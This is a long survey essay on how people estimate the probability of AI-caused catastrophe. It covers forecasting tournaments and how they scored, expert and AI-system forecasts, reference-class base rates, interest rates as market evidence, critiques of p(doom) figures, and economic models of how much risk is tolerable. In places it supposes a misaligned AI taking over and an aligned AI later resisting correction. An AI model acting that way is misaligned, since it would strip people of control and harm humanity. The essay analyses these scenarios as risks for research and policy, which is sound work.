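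One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s summary thought the result should embarrass the concerned side. People with good forecasting records had spent weeks on that side's arguments without raising their estimates even to 1 or 2 percent. This suggested to the reader that the arguments were too weak to overcome the usual unreliability of long chains of reasoning about the future. Another reader noticed that the concerned group's summary of its own position began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, while the skeptics' summary of that position left this out. FRI had concluded that the groups understood each other well, but the skeptics may have missed the argument that Soares and others consider central. Their resistance is still evidence against high estimates, because they spent 80 hours on the subject, far more than most critics ever do.

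### How the 2022 forecasts of AI progress have fared

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the participants had badly underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent.

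| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give a Bayes factor of about 65 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. They are far from independent, because one mistake about the general pace of AI would produce all four gaps, so the appropriate Bayes factor is probably closer to 4 than to 65.

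Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts had also expected more progress than the superforecasters in green technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Neither group beat a simple rule that everything would stay the same or continue its present trend, although combining many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

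Forecasts made since then have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026.

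Forecasters did better on the consequences of AI. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none.

### What the misses imply for the low extinction figures

One answer is that the misses discredit the low figures. Many superforecasters dismissed AI risk partly because they doubted that AI would become very powerful, and if they were wrong about that, their low figures lose much of their support. McCluskey found that many of them saw recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and guessed that about half of the disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI would be this century. The median superforecaster gave a 1 percent chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, compared with the experts' 9 percent.

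The other answer is that the misses hardly matter, because the main dispute was about what AGI would do. Alexander took this view in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* in July 2023. Most participants already expected AGI by 2100, so learning that it would come sooner should not change their estimates much. FRI had contacted a few of them again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and they mostly stood by their forecasts. FRI's scoring also supports this answer, because participants who did well on the 38 resolved questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly.

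The superforecasters' own answers indicate how much the first argument can raise the estimate. Anyone who relied on their 0.38 percent should now give more weight to the 1 percent they gave for a world with AGI by 2070, and perhaps go somewhat higher, since an earlier AGI leaves less time to prepare. The estimate could then be several times higher but would still be far below 50 percent. Better test scores cannot close that gap because they are weak evidence about whether an AI would have dangerous goals or whether people could stop it.

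The misses are stronger evidence against the idea that the superforecasters' record makes their low figure especially trustworthy. That record came from other subjects, and on AI progress they have done worse than the experts. Robins multiplied his estimate by 0.2 because superforecasters put the risk so low, and so large a reduction is now hard to justify. But the experts' better results on AI do not show that their 3 percent figure is right either, since FRI found no link between accuracy and views on extinction within the tournament.

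### The expert panel in 2026

FRI now runs a panel of experts that collects monthly forecasts from 339 people in industry, academia and other fields (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as in the 2022 tournament. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

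| Experts' assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

In 2022 the tournament's AI experts gave 12 percent for the same outcome by 2100. The panel's 5 percent suggests that much of the 2022 gap between experts and superforecasters came from which experts FRI recruited. It does not show that experts have become less worried, because the panel consists of different people. Even the 10 percent for rapid progress is far below 50, and it covers disasters that nine tenths of humanity could survive.

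The median expert on the panel gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, so superforecasters are not generally complacent about AI. Some panelists thought such events would lead governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. titotal hopes that failed takeovers would have the same effect.

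The panel's opinions are changing slowly. In the first round, superforecasters most often expected AI to be the most important technology of the decade. By the eighth round, in 2026, their most common choice was "technology of the century", according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In the same round, the median expert expected most of the panel to agree by 2050 that AGI exists.

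AI has already progressed faster than some of the panel's forecasts. Todd, a panel member, predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. Most members predicted lower scores, but AI reached 94 percent in September 2026. If the panel is also underestimating the probability of the rapid scenario, its 5 percent estimate should be closer to 10 percent.

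### Forecasts by AI systems

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also began publishing forecasts by AI systems, in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). AIRO uses four leading models from different families, which at its launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation. FRI repeats the exercise every week and publishes the median.

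The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the models' September 10 estimates of the chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity: 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The 2100 figure is more than twice the expert panel's and almost the same as the tournament experts' in 2022. Harford reported in October that the 2050 figure was below 5 percent, perhaps because he had seen a later week's results.

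The models' estimates differed considerably. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5 percent. Each model's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 when it assumed faster AI progress over the next six months than it actually predicted.

These forecasts deserve some weight because AI has become very good at ordinary forecasting. In July 2026, a model matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's forecasting test. But the questions on such tests resolve soon and resemble earlier ones. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks researchers still need to find out how quickly this skill declines as questions become less ordinary.

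In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes having already run into this problem when he asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centers. The systems gave 1 and 2.2 percent. Alexander had supported work toward such a treaty and decided the question was too unusual for the systems to judge, but he admitted that he was rejecting their advice the first time it seriously challenged him.

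The AI forecasts are not independent evidence either, because the models have access to the published estimates of experts and superforecasters. Forecasts close to the human range may partly reflect those estimates.

### Good forecasters who give higher figures

Some forecasters with excellent records give far higher estimates than the tournament's superforecasters. In 2022 Samotsvety, a small forecasting team, put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25 percent. Even if only one takeover in ten led to extinction, the extinction risk would be 2.5 percent, more than six times the superforecasters' median.

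Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, was much closer to the superforecasters at the time, at 2 to 2.5 percent. In the forum discussion *This 25% forecast is an order of magnitude different*, a reader asked how two groups of skilled forecasters could differ so widely. Someone replied that Eli Lifland, a member of Samotsvety and one of Carlsmith's reviewers, had a record on Metaculus about as good as the site's combined forecast. Samotsvety's figure therefore can't be dismissed as unskilled forecasting.

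Metaculus users' estimates have also changed a lot. Alexander found that their probability of an AI catastrophe rose from 6 percent in summer 2022 to 15 percent a year later. The estimates vary by question too. Hadshar cites a Metaculus figure of about 4 percent for an AI failure that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about AI for longer and knew more about it than the tournament's superforecasters. That is a reason to give their AI forecasts more weight, but they had close ties to the effective altruism community, so they may have been more worried to begin with. Nobody can yet separate the effect of knowledge from that of prior opinion, for Samotsvety or for the tournament's experts.

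In 2023, Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction by AI in response to the tournament, from 33 percent, about 90 times the superforecasters' median, to between 20 and 25 percent. He could not find a serious fault in how FRI had run the tournament. He did not lower his estimate further, partly because the arguments McCluskey had heard from other superforecasters seemed weak to him, and partly because the experts and superforecasters had not deferred to each other.

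Which forecasters one trusts can matter more than any evidence that has appeared since they made their forecasts. Reaching 50 percent requires a Bayes factor of 3 when starting from Samotsvety's 25 percent for takeover, but 99 when starting from the superforecasters' 1 percent for extinction after AGI. The difference is partly due to the two groups being asked about different outcomes.

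## Base rates and market prices

Superforecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened, then adjust for the details of the case. Anyone can estimate the risk from AI this way without a detailed story about how AI would behave. Another method is to look at interest rates, which should be high if investors expect the world to end. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) lists an essay on each method among the prizewinners.

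### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a group of comparable cases, called a reference class. If 3 of 100 similar bridges have collapsed, an engineer might start by giving a new one a 3 percent chance of collapse. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected dozens of such rates for superhuman AI and sorted them into classes. The table gives the chance of human extinction within 50 years that each class implies.

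| Class | Examples | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New species more capable than existing ones | Humans and large animals; invasive mammals and island birds | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | Inventions that might have seemed able to cause extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products with serious defects | Recalled cars, withdrawn drugs | 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
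| AI systems so far | Serious accidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovas, biological weapons | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than 1,000 times the lowest, and the rates also vary widely within a class. About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out after humans arrived. Taken alone, this case suggests a 50 percent chance that a more intelligent newcomer wipes out a given species. But there are seven other great ape species, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of them has ever driven another species to extinction. Dividing by all eight great ape species lowers the rate to about 6 percent, and dividing by the roughly 450 primate species lowers it to 0.1 percent. Carlsmith similarly points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled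 what happens to them.

Humans took thousands of years to do this damage, so Freitas-Groff also had to guess how fast an AI would act. He gives equal weight to two possibilities. In one, AI acts as slowly as humans did and causes almost no extinctions in 50 years. In the other, its effects depend on how much computing it does, and 50 years is enough for it to cause the full number of extinctions.

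For inventions, he begins at 50 percent, as if he knew nothing, and then counts the inventions that might have seemed likely to cause extinction when they were new. None of them did, so after *n* such inventions the estimate is:

1 / (2 + 2*n*)

Counting nine kinds of threatening invention gives an estimate of 5 percent. Counting about 80 individual inventions from the same history gives 0.6 percent. He expects both figures to be too high because they ignore everything else we know, such as how long humans have already survived. But our survival is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be here to count the inventions if one of them had killed everyone.

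He combines the classes by giving the most weight to new species, less to known extinction threats and much less to the rest. The arithmetic mean is about 4 percent and the geometric mean about 0.03 percent. The arithmetic mean is the better summary, as it was for Bates's simulation. Other ways of interpreting and combining the classes give probabilities of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

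His figures for control are much higher. He estimates that AI would end up with 5 to 60 percent of the resources now available to people, with averages of 16 to 26 percent. He bases these figures partly on governments and corporations, which he treats as agents more intelligent than any one person. People might be better off with AI running part of the economy, so these figures are not probabilities of doom. He expects the total existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, to fall between his figures for extinction and control.

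### How much depends on the choice of class

Some people compare AI takeover to human conquests. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives historical precedents for thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong, and one reader welcomed it as an answer to people who ask how an AI could take over. But a list of successful conquests gives no base rate, because it leaves out failed attempts and strong neighbors who never attacked.

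Freitas-Groff considered using a projection that 90 percent of minority languages will disappear, but left it out because much of this loss comes from assimilation, which is very different from extinction. That is a good reason to exclude it when estimating the chance that everyone dies. But peoples absorbed by a stronger society often lose control of their future, so a reference class of conquered peoples could support a high probability of permanent loss of control.

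A commenter on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* proposed the other human species that existed when *Homo sapiens* arrived as a closer comparison. All of them are extinct, so the rate could be close to 100 percent. Freitas-Groff replied that the true rate was very unclear and probably similar to the rate for species in general, but the comment led him to give the species class more weight.

Skeptics prefer to base the estimate on past predictions of doom that failed. Applying the formula for inventions to 1,000 failed predictions gives a 0.05 percent probability of doom. The essay *On AI Doom* accepts that such a record would be a good reason to discount today's fears, but questions whether earlier generations expected technology to kill everyone. If nuclear weapons are the only earlier case of such an expectation, the formula gives 25 percent.

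The choice of reference class can therefore move the estimate from about 1 in 20,000 to near certainty. Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps picking the class that suits it. They add that AGI would be unlike anything before it, so no class fits well. Yudkowsky has also complained that people use base rates to end a conversation, by dismissing detailed arguments as the kind that usually turn out wrong.

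Freitas-Groff answers that a base rate should start the conversation, and that some classes are plainly more plausible than others. Listing them also shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. Someone who rejects every class still needs a starting figure. With no past cases, the formula for inventions gives 50 percent, but only because it divides the future into doom and no doom, and ignorance alone is no reason to prefer that division to another. Dividing the future equally among extinction, permanent loss of control and survival would give 67 percent for doom, or 33 percent if only extinction counted.

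Base rates can support a 50 percent chance of extinction only if there is a close analogy between AI and humans displacing other species, and that analogy outweighs all the other reference classes. Freitas-Groff concludes that most of the classes do not support a figure that high. Moving from his 4 percent to 50 percent requires evidence about AI itself with a Bayes factor of 24, or about 3,300 if the starting point is 0.03 percent.

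### Why expected doom should raise interest rates

The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) holds that prices reflect all public information, because anyone who notices a mistake can profit from it. In *AGI and the EMH*, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply this idea to real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation. Their argument has three steps:

1. People save money because they expect to be alive later and to have a use for it.
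2. If they expect to die soon, or to become far richer, they have less reason to save, so they lend less and borrow more.
3. With less money on offer and more people wanting it, the interest rate rises.

Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that otherwise your income will stay the same. If you borrow $10 at zero interest, your expected repayment is $5, so borrowing looks like a bargain. It remains a bargain until the interest rate reaches 100 percent, when a 50 percent chance of repaying $20 makes your expected repayment $10.

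Economists summarize the relationship in an equation known as the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate. ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including their yearly chance of dying, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time. If ρ is 1 percent, σ is 1 and growth is 2 percent, the interest rate is 3 percent. If people were sure AI would raise growth to 30 percent a year, the interest rate would be 31 percent.

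Suppose growth stays at 2 percent but people expect a 50 percent chance of extinction within 30 years. Spread evenly, that risk is about 2.3 percent a year, which raises ρ to 3.3 percent and the interest rate to 5.3 percent. If they expect the same risk within ten years, it is almost 7 percent a year, and the interest rate is nearly 10 percent.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), an academic version of the argument, presents evidence from many countries that higher expected growth raises real interest rates. The authors found almost no direct evidence about extinction, and the best they found concerns individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage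 points less likely to finish college. However, a disaster that people expect to survive can lower interest rates, because they save to prepare for it.

Chow and colleagues also built a model around forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They assumed a 15 percent chance that it would be misaligned and kill everyone, and that otherwise the economy would grow 30 percent a year. The model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent if nobody expected such AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent. They concluded that either transformative AI was further away than the forecasts suggested or investors were badly wrong.

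But interest rates are a poor measure of p(doom). In the model, increasing the chance of misalignment from 0 to 100 percent raises the predicted rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent, because a bond that pays out in 30 years is worth little to someone who expects to be dead by then, and almost as little to someone who expects to be very rich.

### Whether investors price extinction at all

Investors correct mistaken prices when they can profit from doing so. An investor who thinks interest rates are too low can bet against government bonds, as Christiano has said he did. If rates rose by 3 percentage points, a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60 percent of its value, so the bet could pay very well. But it pays only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the winnings, which would not happen if doom came suddenly.

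Chow and colleagues reply that this objection holds only if takeoff is very fast and market prices don't reflect it until the end. They add that a person who expects doom can borrow cheaply and spend the money now, whether or not rates ever rise. This is sensible for that person, but one household's extra spending doesn't noticeably affect the bond market. A large fund could move prices, but it has little reason to study the question. As a commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* argued, no analyst is paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1 or 10 percent.

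Another commenter thought that most traders had not assigned a probability to transformative AI, so prices could not reflect one. Others cited COVID-19, when US share prices began to crash only on February 20, 2020, weeks after some forum members had started stocking up on supplies. Defenders of the market answered that the virus was not clearly spreading in several other countries until that week.

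The objection about incentives is strong for moderate risks because they would have little effect on interest rates. A 10 percent chance of extinction spread over 30 years should add only about a third of a percentage point to real rates. The 10-year real yield rose almost that much in ten days in November 2026, from 2.63 to 2.92 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

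### What interest rates have done since 2022

Real rates have risen substantially since *AGI and the EMH* appeared. The US 10-year real yield rose from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 to 2.95 percent in early December 2026, according to *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026). The 30-year real yield rose from the same level to around 3 percent by August 2026, close to an 18-year high.

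Rising interest rates are what one would expect if investors had begun to take transformative AI seriously, but there are more ordinary explanations. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had already sold almost $220 billion of bonds that year, twice as much as in all of 2025. They were competing for money with a US government whose deficit was about 6 percent of GDP. Borrowing to build data centers pushes up interest rates whether or not investors expect extinction. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames the deficit, because long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in November.

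*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined how bond yields moved around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls came mostly around releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner. Under a simple version of the theory, they imply that the average release lowered the yearly probability investors assign to an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd if faster progress toward AGI made both outcomes seem less likely.

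Some evidence suggests that the falls had another cause. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* reports that the gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked bonds narrowed around 17 AI events. A change in the probability of extinction alone should not affect the bonds' relative prices, Andrews and Farboodi explain, because extinction would make both equally worthless. The paper suggests that investors expected AI to improve the government's finances. The theory may also be wrong about growth. In Maresca's model in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the return on safe bonds falls to almost zero even though AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent.

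In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. It has risen by about 1 percentage point in the United States since 2020, but their estimates of it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the days around AI news. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

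The 10-year real yield is just below 3 percent, so bond investors are clearly not pricing in a 50 percent chance of extinction within ten years, which would add almost 7 percentage points to the yield. The same chance over 30 years would add 2.3 points, which would fit today's 30-year yield only if all other influences on it totaled less than 1 percent. Anyone who estimates a 50 percent chance over either period must therefore think that investors are wrong or are not considering extinction at all, and the second is quite plausible. Much higher rates would not show that 50 percent was right, because investors might be expecting rapid growth instead. Low rates also do not count against a high P(doom|AGI), because an investor who was certain that AGI would kill everyone would still buy 30-year bonds if they thought AGI was a century away.

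## Whether the numbers are reliable enough to act on

Surveys, forecasting tournaments, base rates and multiplying the probabilities of premises give estimates that differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, and each method has serious weaknesses. Some critics conclude that p(doom) figures should not be used in decisions, or at least not in government decisions.

### The case for ignoring the figures

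Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can convince a skeptic in only three ways, and that none works for extinction by AI.

Most forecasts rely on how often something has happened before. An insurer predicts car accidents from the records of similar drivers, and a different set of records might change the estimate by about 20 percent. Nobody has such records for AI doom. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual substitutes, such as extinct animals or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff estimated a risk of at most 0.1 percent from the record of AI accidents, but that record doesn't help much because, as titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, it covers only today's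 systems.

A tested theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ever ended a civilization, but scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparably tested theory of technical progress or of how governments will respond to it.

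A forecaster's good record on questions such as elections may not show skill at predicting extinction, and scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating a tiny risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. But assigning zero probability to an event that then happens can permanently ruin a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this imbalance pushes estimates up, and that estimates also rise because worried people tend to take up AI safety and forecasting.

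The point about scoring is a good reason to distrust a choice between 1 percent and one in a million. It is a weak reason to distrust a figure of 50 percent, because a forecaster who kept giving even odds to events that happen 5 percent of the time would have a noticeably poor score within twenty questions. The doubt about whether forecasting skill carries over applies to both high and low figures.

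Narayanan and Kapoor nonetheless argue that those who want restrictions on AI must defend their numbers, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development. One reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also work if the risk is high. If nobody knows the probability, a government that rules out restrictions is treating it as low without knowing that it is.

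### Warnings without percentages

Hubinger's post in September 2026 prompted new criticism. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that averaging experts' estimates only turns many baseless numbers into one. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected that most people who hear "10 percent" from a head of alignment science assume that he has evidence and special expertise. Epidemiologists forecasting COVID-19 could study earlier outbreaks, but AI researchers have nothing similar. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong instead of giving a number.

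Harford doubts that even an accurate figure would help. He retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether customers would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that correctly put p(doom) at 20 percent would still not know which kind of failure to prepare for.

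Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, gives similar advice to people who are trying to reduce existential risk, although he has no objection to subjective probabilities. He thinks the term is ambiguous and requires an audience to accept two strange ideas at once, that AI may kill everyone and that one can put a percentage on this. People who dislike either idea may reject both. Campaigners persuaded the world to worry about nuclear war and climate change without making probability theory central to their case. King also complains that some people now quote a high p(doom) to show which group they belong to. A commenter replied that believing AI may well kill everyone sets a person apart far more than using the term does.

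### What a decision implies

Officials who refuse to state a probability of AI doom still act on one. The US government generally values preventing a death at $10 million, according to Gilson (2026), so the lives of about 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion. If officials turn down a $34 billion program that they believe would eliminate the risk of extinction by AI, they are acting as though that risk were below 1 in 100,000. If they believe the program would remove only a tenth of the risk, the implied limit is 1 in 10,000. Either limit might be right.

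Stating numbers can also reveal disagreements between people who use the same words. Lina Khan, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this to show how differently people interpret the same number. But they would use the term only for someone whose estimate was about a thousandth of Khan's. If Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed the difference.

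In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman, who then worked at Metaculus, defends using probabilities for such events in policy. She argues that they let people check who has been right about AI progress and that they can be used alongside scenarios, which partly answers Harford. The check works for events that resolve soon, but not for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor, on the other side of the debate, also favor forecasts of AI milestones.

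Yudkowsky dislikes the term p(doom) too. In the forum discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a commenter replied that anyone trying to prevent an AI takeover needs at least a rough estimate of how likely it is. The commenter's own work involves separate estimates for cases in which AI does or does not scheme, or in which the leading company is three years ahead. These are more useful than an overall probability because they help show where effort would lower the risk.

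A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out another reason why a total is a poor guide to policy. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids if people do nothing and compare it with the risk if people build defenses. AI has no clear equivalent of doing nothing, because companies already try to make their products controllable so they can sell them.

### Ranges as wide as 10 to 90 percent

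Some experts give a range instead of a single number. Karnofsky and Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, have both answered 10 to 90 percent. The range may mean the person would choose a different figure on a different day. It may also be an imprecise probability, meaning no single figure within the range represents the person's opinion.

An imprecise credence differs from a credence of exactly 50 percent in the bets a person would accept. Someone with a credence of exactly 50 percent would pay $49 for a ticket worth $100 if doom occurs, and would sell one for $51. Someone with an imprecise credence of 10 to 90 percent would buy the ticket only for $10 or less and sell one only for $90 or more.

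A range such as 10 to 90 percent gives no more reason to act on 50 percent than on 10. Midpoints don't settle which figure to use, because there is more than one way to calculate them. For 10 to 90 percent, the average and the geometric mean of the odds both give 50 percent, but for Legg's "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", the average is 27.5 percent and the geometric mean of the odds gives 19 percent. A very cautious person might act on the worst figure in the range, which for 10 to 90 percent is 90 percent rather than 50.

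A wide range of estimates can still be precise enough to act on if every figure in it leads to the same choice. A range of 10 to 90 percent is enough for someone who would support a pause at any risk above 5 percent, but not for someone whose threshold is 50 percent.

Even a forecast of exactly 50 percent can reflect almost complete ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die with three visible faces, one marked with a star and two blank, so between one and four of its faces have stars. Lohn calls the lowest possible probability of rolling a star, 1/6, its Belief, and the highest, 4/6, its Plausibility. The gap between them is due to ignorance of the hidden faces. A forecaster who went by the visible faces alone would give a probability of 1/3.

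For AI, Lohn divides an expert's opinion into certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability of catastrophe is the first divided by the sum of the first two. The table applies this formula to three imaginary experts.

| Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 50% |
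| 0.1% | 1.1% | 98.8% | 8% |

The second expert knows almost nothing, and one percentage point of evidence against catastrophe would make their view the same as the third expert's. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to ask for the strength of the evidence on each side as well as the probability. He admits that the answers would also be guesses, and combining them is difficult. If two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32 percent. If they are instead certain of safety for the rest, it is 3 or 4 percent, depending on the method. But the two questions are easy to ask, and the answers would help policymakers distinguish a well-supported 50 percent from one based on almost no evidence.

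### How much risk would be worth taking

Suppose AGI either kills everyone or brings a good future, and extinction has a value of zero. Building AGI is then better than never building it only if the risk is below this limit:

highest acceptable risk = 1 − (value of the future without AGI ÷ value of a good future with AGI)

If success would make the future 10 percent more valuable, the limit is about 9 percent. It reaches 50 percent only if success would make the future twice as valuable.

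*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) puts economic values into this comparison. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The result depends mainly on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so welfare can grow without limit. With a risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and even infinite wealth would raise today's welfare by only a sixth.

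In Jones's simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption at the start, and this ratio rises as people get richer. Society should keep using AI until the ratio reaches ten, because after that the expected loss of life outweighs the gain in consumption. With logarithmic utility this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society should never start using AI, because the expected loss is worth 12 percent of a year's consumption, more than the 10 percent gain.

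A second model treats extinction as a one-time risk that people take when they first adopt the technology. The table gives the highest risk worth taking when the alternative is a world without AI that grows by 2 percent a year.

| Preferences | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and people live 200 years instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic | 35% | 93% | 57% |
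| Risk aversion of 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Risk aversion of 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because an extra year of life, unlike extra wealth, does not lose value as people get richer. In one of Jones's examples, where AI doubles everyone's lifespan and future generations count as much as the present one, the limit is exactly 50 percent.

Jones notes that the models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and many people would disagree. The models also leave out the option of waiting until researchers have made AI safer. Allowing for either would make the gamble less attractive.

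In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner calculate p(doom) from four probabilities, which they first set to match well-known estimates. Setting all four to 50 percent gives a p(doom) of only 19 percent, so being unsure about every step does not lead to a figure of 50 percent. One scenario that reaches 48 percent assumes a 70 percent chance of transformative AI, a 90 percent chance that it takes over, a 40 percent chance that it is misaligned, and a 60 percent chance that an aligned AI later resists correction.

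They then calculate how much risk a planner acting for all of humanity should accept. In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, the planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year, and risk aversion is 1.5. The highest tolerable chance of immediate extinction is 0.28 percent in that case, but 45 percent with logarithmic utility.

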